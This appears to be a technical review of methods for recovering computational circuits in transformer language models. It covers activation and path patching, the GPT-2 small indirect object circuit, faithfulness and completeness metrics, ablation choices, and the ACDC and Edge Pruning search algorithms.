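# Recovering computational circuits in transformer models: granularity, cost and faithfulness

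## What a circuit in a transformer is

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that aims to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) traces the field back to work on image models, where researchers identified units that respond to curves and followed their connections to units that respond to more complex shapes. Much of the research has since moved to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Nobody can understand all of a language model's computation, so researchers study circuits in the hope of understanding the part that matters for one behaviour.

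### The transformer as a graph

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it. Between input and output, the model holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token, and each layer adds to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the sum of what earlier layers have added.

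Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both add to each token's stream. An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. It computes a set of weights over the tokens so far (its attention pattern), mixes their streams in those proportions, and adds a linear transformation of the mixture to the current token's stream. The head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, while its value and output matrices determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues show that one can study these two halves separately. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix before adding the result back to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the block's neurons.

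Because all outputs are added to the same stream, the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones. A head in layer 2 can therefore directly affect the input of a head in layer 9. This lets us draw the model as a graph, in which a node is a unit of computation, here a head or an MLP block, and an edge is the direct influence of one unit on a later one. Influence runs only from earlier components to later ones, so the graph has no loops and is called a directed acyclic graph. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits and accounts for the chosen behaviour. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, add that it should be the minimal such subgraph. In practice, people rarely prove that a circuit is minimal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically test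 whether a set of components is sufficient, without claiming that it is the smallest one.

The number of edges grows much faster than the number of nodes. A toy transformer with two layers, each with two heads and one MLP, has 8 nodes including the input and the output. These form 28 pairs, and every pair has an edge except the two heads within each layer, which run in parallel. That leaves 26 edges. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied more than any other, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, so it has 158 nodes. Hanna and colleagues put its edges at 32,491. The total matches exactly if each head has separate query, key and value inputs, which gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits.

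Researchers make choices when they draw a transformer's graph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) notes that the software adds everything into one running total and never computes the edges one by one. Researchers also choose the granularity. They can split heads into queries, keys and values, split MLPs into neurons, or give every token position its own copy of each node.

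### A sentence with two names

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", as English speakers do. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They chose it because it uses real language and can be solved by a short procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

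The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The model's score was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task and reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because the right name must have a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary, not only the wrong name.

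### Activation patching

Activation patching is the standard tool for finding which of the 144 heads matter for this sentence. Using three runs, it replaces an activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in output.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence as it stands, and the researcher records the logit difference.
2. In the counterfactual run, the model reads a minimally changed prompt that calls for a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer is "John". The researcher saves the output of every head.
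3. In the patched run, the model reads the original sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with the saved one and lets everything after it recompute.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the counterfactual run and 1.4 in the patched run. The patch moves the logit difference by 2.1, out of the gap of 7 between the clean and counterfactual runs, so the head gets a score of 0.3. Repeating the patched run for each head shows where the model handles the difference between the two sentences.

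The score reflects only the difference between the two sentences. Both contain a repeated name, so a head that only detects that some name occurs twice would do the same thing in both and score zero. Detecting that head requires changing the second "John" to a third name, so that no name repeats.

The patch can also run the other way, with clean activations going into the counterfactual run. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the method in this form in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The two directions do not give mirror-image results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if A and B both work. Patching counterfactual activations into A in the clean run breaks the answer, so this direction finds A. Patching clean activations into A in the counterfactual run does nothing, because B is still wrong.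 If C needs only one of A and B, patching A in the clean run has no effect because B still works, while patching A in the counterfactual run restores the answer. Roughly, patching counterfactual activations into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and patching clean activations into the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient.

The methods above patch nodes. To test an edge, one overwrites what the head sends to a single later component and leaves the inputs to all other components unchanged. Wang and colleagues introduced this variant for language models under the name path patching, and used it as their main tool for building their circuit by hand.

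### The circuit found by hand

The researchers worked backwards from the logits. They took replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but leave no right answer. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly and found a handful in the last layers. Three of these, which they called name mover heads, attend mostly to "Mary" from the end of the sentence. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers passed name tokens directly through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

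A second sweep, over edges into the name movers' queries, showed why they attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first one. Further experiments showed that these S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass on partly which name to avoid and, more strongly, which position to avoid. A third sweep traced this information back to heads that are active at the second "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. Some match the repeated token directly. Others are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it, using the output of heads that copy each token's identity to the next position.

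Unexpectedly, two heads push the output away from the right answer, which may limit the damage from confident mistakes. When the team removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. The team added eight of these backup name movers, bringing the circuit to 26 heads in 7 classes, or 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Conmy and colleagues later described the circuit as a set of 1,041 edges.

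Replacing every head outside the circuit with its average output preserved 87% of the logit difference. This is a good result, but the team also reported gaps in the account. They left all the MLPs running, and the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. They also searched for sets of circuit heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing some of these sets left the two up to 3.09 logits apart, so the model must be using something that the circuit lacks. The circuit did suggest a way to make the model fail. If it works by discarding duplicated names, then adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" should cause errors, and the model's rate of preferring the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. The team concedes that one could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

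The labour this took motivated most of the later work. Each class of heads required a sweep of patching experiments, an inspection of attention patterns, and tests designed for that class, all for one template-like task in a model that was already small by 2022 standards. Quicker methods miss some of the heads, as Zhang and Nanda found when they patched whole heads one at a time, using the swapped-name prompt and the logit difference. They counted a head as found if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. They recovered three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers, and concluded that path patching and extensive manual inspection were both necessary.

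### Why heads and neurons are awkward units

Even with a perfect list of heads, a label that fits a head on one task may be wrong on another, because a head has no single job. Researchers knew induction heads, for example, as heads that continue repeated sequences: having seen A then B, they raise the odds of B at the next A. In the indirect object circuit, they supply a position instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Circuit Tracing* that large components play many unrelated roles across the range of text a model handles.

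Dividing a circuit into single neurons does not always separate its concepts, since many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated ones. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can fit three directions at 120 degrees to each other. Activating one of them then registers as minus one half along each of the other two, which is tolerable if the concepts seldom occur together. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more directions that barely interfere. Transformers are under clear pressure to share dimensions, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers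 outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1.

If concepts are directions and not neurons, one can try to learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. With x for the activation, and leaving out constant terms:

x ≈ D f(E x)

The encoder matrix E computes one number per feature, and there are usually many more features than dimensions. The function f keeps the clearly positive numbers and sets the rest to zero, so only a few features are active on any given token. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction for one feature. Many features match something people can name.

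A transcoder has the same parts and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

MLP(x) ≈ D f(E x)

The change matters a great deal for circuits because an SAE describes the model's state at only one point. With one SAE before an MLP and another after it, a researcher knows which features go in and which come out, but the steps between still involve thousands of neurons that are hard to interpret. A transcoder can replace the MLP. Each of its features has a direction it reads and a direction it writes, so a researcher can calculate how strongly one feature feeds another without going through the neurons. However, the replacement may compute the right output in a different way from the original, a risk Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

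### Three questions for every method

Methods for recovering circuits differ in how fine their units are, the resources they need, and how faithful the resulting circuits are. Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated (its information removed, for instance by setting activations to their average).

The choice of nodes involves a trade-off between detail, computation and faithfulness. Testing one edge by patching takes a run of the model, so a single sweep over GPT-2 small at the level of heads and MLPs takes 32,491 runs for each prompt. ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, automates that work but still requires the runs. Splitting the MLPs into neurons gives 3,072 neurons per layer and more than 600 million edges between neurons in different layers, even before separating token positions, which is far too many to test one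 at a time. Learned features may be easier to interpret than neurons, but someone has to train the SAE or transcoder first, and the features in the circuit can't explain any part of the model's computation that it fails to reconstruct.

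## Specifying the behaviour and the ablation

Before searching for a circuit, researchers have to turn the behaviour into an experiment. They need prompts that produce the behaviour, counterfactual prompts for comparison, a metric for scoring the output, and a rule for what replaces the activations they remove. Different choices can lead to different circuits for what sounds like the same task.

### The counterfactual prompt

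The counterfactual prompt determines which part of the task the experiment examines. In the sentence about Mary and John, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" still leaves a repeated name, so the experiment misses the heads that detect repetition. Replacing it with a third name reveals them. Another option is to change the first two names to "Anna" and "Peter" and keep the last "John". This removes "Mary", so the experiment also finds components that copy the answer from earlier in the sentence.

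When Zhang and Nanda used new names, almost every technique they tried found all three name mover heads, including the two missed with the swapped name. They recommend testing several counterfactuals where the task allows it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, go further and argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task.

The counterfactual should also be text the model can process normally, with the same number of tokens as the original so that positions line up. Some studies corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of key tokens, but Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise does more than remove information. On ordinary sentences, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. A swapped-name prompt preserves this pattern with the names' roles exchanged, but after noise was added to the second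 "John", the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the normal output of the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

The choice between adding noise and swapping the subject can affect a study's main finding. Earlier work using noise had located the recall of facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, in the early-middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in those layers was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped subject. On some arithmetic tasks, however, the swap gave the sharper peak.

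### The output metric

The logit difference depends on only two tokens, so a head that raises the logits of all names equally has no effect on it. This helps to isolate the choice between the two names, but a circuit can match the model's logit difference and still copy the model poorly. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% on average, so about half the probability is on tokens that are neither name. A circuit that lowered both names by five logits would have the same logit difference but almost never produce either one.

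The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

KL = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit, respectively, give to token t. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. KL divergence needs no list of right and wrong answers, so researchers can use it on any text. Conmy and colleagues found it the simplest and most robust metric to optimise on all their tasks except one, which involved completing the documentation of a Python function. However, it also measures parts of the prediction that may be irrelevant to the behaviour being studied, such as whether a name should come next at all. It also penalises any departure from the model, so a circuit that prefers "Mary" more strongly than the model does gets a higher logit difference but a worse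 KL divergence.

Some studies measure the probability of the right answer, which can hide components that oppose that answer. After a swap, GPT-2 small gives the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so patching in a head that opposes it can lower the probability by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda therefore missed one of the two opposing heads when they used the probability metric. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads, although the logit difference still revealed them.

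### What replaces a removed activation

Suppose a head's output, measured along one direction, is 6 on the original prompt and 4 on the counterfactual prompt. Across the dataset it stays between 4 and 6 and averages 5. Ablating the head could then mean any of the following:

| Ablation | New value | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including the constant part of the output |
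| Mean | 5 | Whatever varies across the reference prompts |
| Counterfactual | 4 | Whatever differs between the two prompts |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss, perhaps 5.3 | Whatever is specific to the individual prompt |

Zero ablation takes the model furthest from its normal states in this example, because later layers never receive a 0 from this head. Wang and colleagues avoided it because later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues also found its results noisy.

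Mean ablation preserves whatever the reference prompts have in common. Every indirect object sentence repeats a name, and averaging over those sentences would have preserved the signal that a name repeats, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead. They averaged separately for each template so that each position kept its grammatical role. A mean can still be a state that the model never reaches. For example, if a head outputs 4 on half the sentences and 6 on the other half, its mean is 5, which no sentence produces.

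Counterfactual ablation, also called resample ablation, uses values that the model produces on another prompt, although mixing activations from two prompts may create combinations that no single prompt would. It also adds information. If the other prompt swaps the names, the replacement activations favour "John", so the circuit has to overcome evidence for the wrong answer. Using a third name instead removes the evidence for "Mary" and adds less evidence for "John".

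Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a component with the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss. They aim to measure the effect of removing the component's information without adding damage from a badly chosen value. They report smaller circuits with lower loss than those found with earlier ablation methods. However, the best constant may be a value the model never produces, and on a task where the right answer rarely changes, it could supply part of the answer.

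### Faithfulness and completeness

A widely used formula, which appears in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), puts the circuit's score on a scale between the fully ablated model and the intact one:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric, usually the average logit difference, and M is the full model. C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated. If the full model scores 3.5, the empty circuit −0.5 and the circuit 3.1, then faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9.

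Subtracting the empty circuit's score excludes behaviour that survives without the circuit. Wang and colleagues don't subtract it. Their figure of 87% is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also omits the subtraction, but divides probabilities instead. On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. If the fully ablated model still gave it 0.3, an empty circuit would score 0.31 by this method and 0 by the normalised formula.

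Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out parts that oppose the right answer, such as the two heads that push GPT-2 small away from the right name. If leaving them out raises the circuit's logit difference to 4.3, its faithfulness is 4.8 / 4 = 1.2. The best score is still 1, because this circuit does the task better than the model and so describes the model less well. Real circuits can score far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores both much lower and much higher than 1 for circuits in Pythia-70M, a small research model. Two circuits in Google's larger Gemma-2-2B scored 0.07 and 0.23.

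Completeness uses the same scale but ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running:

completeness = (m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M \ C is the model without the circuit. If it scores 0.3, completeness is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. Lower is better under this definition, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a perfect circuit as one with faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) instead measures completeness by how far removing the circuit moves the output from the full model's, so higher is better.

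A high completeness score can show that a circuit is missing a backup. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same circuit, and either copy is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds one copy gets a faithfulness of 1, but ablating it leaves the other copy working, so completeness is also 1. A low score is weaker evidence that nothing is missing. If a behaviour depends on a chain of ten heads, ablating any one head destroys the behaviour, so a circuit containing only one of them gets a completeness of 0. Mueller and colleagues doubt the measure because performance is easy to reduce.

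Wang and colleagues use a stricter test, searching for sets of heads whose removal makes the circuit and the model behave differently. Their circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could only sample them. Even so, random subsets were enough to show that a simpler circuit, without the backup and opposing heads, was incomplete, though it was about as faithful as the full one. Hanna and colleagues point out more generally that many circuits can be equally faithful, but few should be both faithful and complete.

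### How much the scores depend on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, raised the concern that a faithfulness score may reflect the test as much as the circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then rescored three published circuits:

- The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small.
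- A circuit that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation, in a four-layer model without MLPs.
- A circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays, in Pythia-2.8B.

For the indirect object circuit, ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using counterfactual activations instead of means lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, also lowered it. The published score was 87%, but some combinations of these choices scored above 100% and others below 0%. The researchers were particularly concerned that ablating edges at specific positions, the test that best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well over 100%.

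Scores rose when the team computed the mean activations over more sentences, and they were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. The result also depended on whether the team averaged the logit differences before dividing or calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%, but averaging the two percentages gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. If the model's own difference on a prompt is close to zero, that prompt's percentage can become very large, which probably explains why a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The spread was wide even without these outliers, so a circuit that matches the model on average may fail to match it on many individual sentences.

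The other two circuits were also sensitive to the ablation method. The Python circuit scored much better when the team replaced edges with means than with counterfactual activations. For the sports circuit, mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, which is chance for three sports. Counterfactual ablation gave 0%, because the replacement activations came from an athlete who plays a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under this ablation. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a full circuit, so this result does not refute it.

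Tiny transformers compiled from a known program, rather than trained, show why there may be no single correct circuit. One of these models outputs the proportion of "x" tokens so far. An edge from its input to an attention head carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under counterfactual ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods that use or approximate counterfactual ablation against the circuit for zero ablation, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the correct answer to the ablation and adapted the methods to score edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

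Faithfulness scores are still meaningful despite these results, because part of the variation comes from ablations that test different things. Zero ablation, for example, tests whether a circuit includes the components that decide a name should come next, whereas under mean ablation that decision is already made. Some choices also have a right answer, since a circuit made of edges should be tested by ablating edges. The evidence covers three circuits found by hand, plus the compiled models, so we cannot infer from it how much scores vary in general. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning that the ablation can change the recovered circuit, and finds that scores also rise when a test keeps all of a node's outgoing edges rather than only those in the circuit.

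The MIB benchmark fixes the counterfactual for each prompt, uses the normalised formula throughout, and scores each method at many circuit sizes. It also separates finding the parts that help with a task from matching the model, including the parts that hurt performance, two goals that researchers had often mixed. These rules make comparisons between methods fairer, but the results still depend on the benchmark's counterfactuals.

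Readers can therefore interpret a faithfulness score only if the report states the prompts and counterfactuals, the metric and how it was averaged, what was ablated and what values replaced it, and which parts of the model were left running. The report should also give the raw scores and their spread. For the worked example, an adequate statement might be: "We tested 500 sentences. At every token position, we replaced all edges outside the circuit, including those from MLPs, with their values on a prompt where a third name replaces the second 'John'. The average logit difference was 3.1, compared with 3.5 for the full model and −0.5 for the empty circuit. Faithfulness, calculated from these averages, was 0.9, and half of the sentences scored between 0.7 and 1.1."

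## Searching for a subgraph by ablation: ACDC and learned masks

After choosing the prompts, metric and ablation, researchers still have to search for the circuit. Each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges can be in the circuit or out of it, so the number of possible subgraphs has nearly 10,000 digits, far too many to try. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) tests the edges one at a time and permanently keeps or removes each one. Learned-mask methods instead use gradient descent to adjust a mask over all the edges at once. Both methods ablate edges during the search and evaluate the remaining subgraph by its output.

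### How ACDC works

ACDC automates the patching experiments that Wang and colleagues ran by hand. The researcher still chooses the behaviour and the graph, and still has to explain what the surviving parts do. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output:

```
H = full graph of the model
for each node v in H, from the output back to the input:
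    for each node w with an edge into v:
        H_new = H without the edge w → v
        if KL(model, H_new) − KL(model, H) < τ:
            H = H_new
return H
```

Where the subgraph H lacks an edge, the receiving node gets the sender's output on the counterfactual prompt. KL(model, H) is the average KL divergence of H from the model. The researcher sets the threshold τ, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

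Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, in the same layer, and either one can copy the right name to the output. The input also has a direct edge to the output, which makes five edges. With τ = 0.1, and with B visited before A, the search runs as follows:

| Edge tested | KL before | KL without the edge | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Delete |
| A → output | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.86 | Keep |
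| Input → output | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Delete |
| Input → B | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 | Delete |
| Input → A | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.86 | Keep |

The resulting circuit is input → A → output. Deleting B's output edge did little damage because A was still working, but after that A became essential. If the search visits A first, it deletes A's output edge and ends with input → B → output. Both circuits are faithful, but neither shows that the model has a backup.

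Conmy and colleagues found the same failure in a one-layer transformer that they built for the purpose. Its MLP outputs 1 if either of two heads outputs 1, and ACDC kept only one of the heads. The order of visits also mattered in a trained two-layer model that continues repeated sequences. Visiting the heads within a layer from the lowest index to the highest gave better results there than their usual order, which was the reverse.

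The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total damage. In the table, two harmless-looking deletions raised the KL divergence to 0.06. A search over GPT-2 small makes more than 30,000 deletions, so small increases can add up. Researchers therefore have to measure the finished circuit's faithfulness separately.

### What ACDC recovered

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five tasks with known circuits. Three were language tasks: indirect object identification, completing a Python function's documentation, and Greater-Than, described below. The other two used tiny transformers compiled from known programs. The team treated each known circuit as the correct answer and ran ACDC at many thresholds. For each run, they calculated the share of the known circuit's edges that ACDC recovered and the share of other edges it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the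 second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that separates the two groups of edges perfectly and about 0.5 for random guessing.

The table shows these areas for the language tasks, using counterfactual ablation. The last column is for subnetwork probing, an older method that learns masks on nodes. The team adapted this method for comparison.

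| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own metric | Node masks with KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 |

ACDC did slightly better than node masks on all three tasks when both used KL divergence. But switching to each task's own metric made ACDC much worse on two of them.

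ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small assigns more probability to continuations above 17. The metric is the probability of the later years minus that of the earlier ones, and the counterfactual prompts use a start year ending in 01, so almost every two-digit continuation is a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

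This result is impressive for an automatic search, but ACDC found only about a quarter of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version of the manual circuit. The run also used the task's own metric, for which the area under the curve was only 0.461. The team drew its curves pessimistically, which lowers the areas somewhat. Even so, one good threshold does not mean that the method separates the edges well in general.

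On the indirect object task, one run found nine heads, all of them in the manual circuit and together sufficient for the task. It missed the two heads that oppose the right answer. A much lower threshold recovered those two, along with many heads outside the manual circuit. With logit difference as the metric, no threshold recovered the two opposing heads, because deleting a head that opposes the right answer improves the score.

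When ACDC's circuit differs from a manual one, ACDC is not always wrong. For the Python task, ACDC found a circuit of 98 edges with a KL divergence of 0.67. Keeping all 464 edges among the heads that researchers had identified by hand gave a worse KL divergence, 0.83, and a worse logit difference. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the manual circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss some important ones.

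### Why the search is slow

Every test requires running the model on all the prompts, so the running time grows with both the number of edges and the number of prompts. The nine-head run took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU, using 50 prompts and a coarser graph that did not split heads into queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) includes a later comparison on an H100, a faster GPU, in which the search took 5.2 hours for 200 prompts and 11.3 hours for 400.

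A larger model has more edges and also takes longer to run. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from Meta, has about 120 times as many edges as GPT-2 small (3.87 million) and about 110 times as many parameters. If the time for each run grew in proportion to the parameters, the 5.2-hour search would take about eight years on the same hardware.

AutoCircuit, a software library from Miller and colleagues, speeds up the runs without changing the algorithm. A transformer never computes its edges separately, so there is no edge value to overwrite. AutoCircuit instead adds the difference between the replacement and the normal output to the receiving component's input, which lets it replace any set of edges in a single run. Miller and colleagues report that it is significantly faster than the earlier implementations they tested. ACDC still has to test edges one at a time, so the number of tests stays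 the same.

### Learning a gate for every edge

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, replaces these separate tests with training. It leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge a gate z between 0 and 1. The receiving component then gets a mixture:

z · y + (1 − z) · ỹ

Here y is the sender's output on the original prompt and ỹ its output on the counterfactual prompt. If these are 6 and 4, a gate of 0.75 passes on 5.5. Since the model's output changes smoothly with every gate, one backward pass computes how a small change in each gate would affect the loss, and training can adjust all the gates at once.

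The loss combines fidelity and sparsity:

loss = KL(model, circuit) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The KL term keeps useful gates open, while the other terms close gates until the share of removed edges, s, approaches a target t. The target starts at zero and rises gradually, and training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ so that s keeps up with it. For GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps and raised the target over the first 2,500.

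A gate that settled near 0.5 would leave its edge neither in the circuit nor out of it. To avoid this, Edge Pruning samples each gate at random during training. It stretches the range of values to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so many gates are exactly 0 or 1. Training shifts each gate's distribution towards one end.

The last step rounds every gate to 0 or 1, using a cutoff that makes the share of open gates equal the average gate value. If four gates end at 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, their average is 0.5, so two edges stay. Bhaskar and colleagues also added a gate for each node, which can shut off all its outgoing edges at once. Without these node gates, very small circuits were hard to reach in training.

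The main drawback is memory use. Every component now receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the model has to store each output separately instead of adding it to a running total. In GPT-2 small, this means storing up to 157 vectors per token.

### How learned masks compare with ACDC

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on an indirect object dataset with 30 templates and scored the circuits on prompts the search had not used. Every circuit in the table keeps about 3.4% of the edges, and every run used one H100.

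| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours, KL 0.92 | 11.3 hours, KL 0.88 | Too slow to run |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes, KL 0.25 | 49 minutes, KL 0.22 | 51 minutes, KL 0.20 |

Edge Pruning takes about the same time in each column because the number of training steps is fixed. It also found a circuit with 1.2% of the edges that was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. This advantage was also large on Greater-Than, but small on a single-template version of the indirect object task and on a task about choosing "he" or "she". Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that judging edges one at a time is good enough for simple tasks like the last two.

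ACDC and Edge Pruning both recovered the circuits of two compiled transformers perfectly under zero ablation. Their overlap with the manual circuits was also similar, with Edge Pruning slightly ahead on the indirect object task and slightly behind on Greater-Than. Since neither comparison clearly favors one method, the case for learned masks depends on faithfulness and speed.

Learned masks do not solve the problem of backups. If either of two components is enough on its own, the sparsity term rewards removing one of them, and nothing in the loss rewards completeness. In Conmy and colleagues' test with two interchangeable heads, the node masks also recovered only one. Bhaskar and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in GPT-2 small. When they deleted single edges from both the circuit and the full model, edges important to the model were also important to the circuit. But some edges affected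 only the circuit, perhaps because the full model had backups that the circuit lacked. They advise checking any finding from a circuit on the full model.

### A circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning at a larger scale by running it on CodeLlama-13B. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit using prompts with an instruction, and another using prompts with three solved examples.

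| Part of the model kept | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit contains less than 0.04% of the model's edges and comes within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on the prompts used to find it. The circuits share 653 edges, and accuracy with only these edges is well above the 50% expected from guessing. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model handles the two kinds of prompt with largely the same mechanism. Accuracy drops when each circuit is run on the other kind of prompt, which suggests that each kind also needs some parts of its own.

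The accuracy figures make the circuits look closer to the model than they are. The instruction circuit gave a different answer from the model on 10% of the prompts, and the examples circuit on 8.75%. A circuit of over 1,000 edges is also hard to understand. The team described a pair of heads that seem to combine an operator with the values on either side of it, but left the rest unexplained.

Each run took around 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or about 1,120 GPU-hours, whereas a typical GPT-2 run took 45 minutes on one H100. The longer runs used a lot of compute, but they were far more practical than testing 3.87 million edges one at a time.

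### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson developed another way to train the gates, uniform gradient sampling, which gives each edge a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. For each prompt, a gate is usually fully open or fully closed, but with probability θ(1 − θ) it takes a random value in between. With θ = 0.9, the gate is fully open 85.5% of the time, fully closed 5.5% and partly open 9%.

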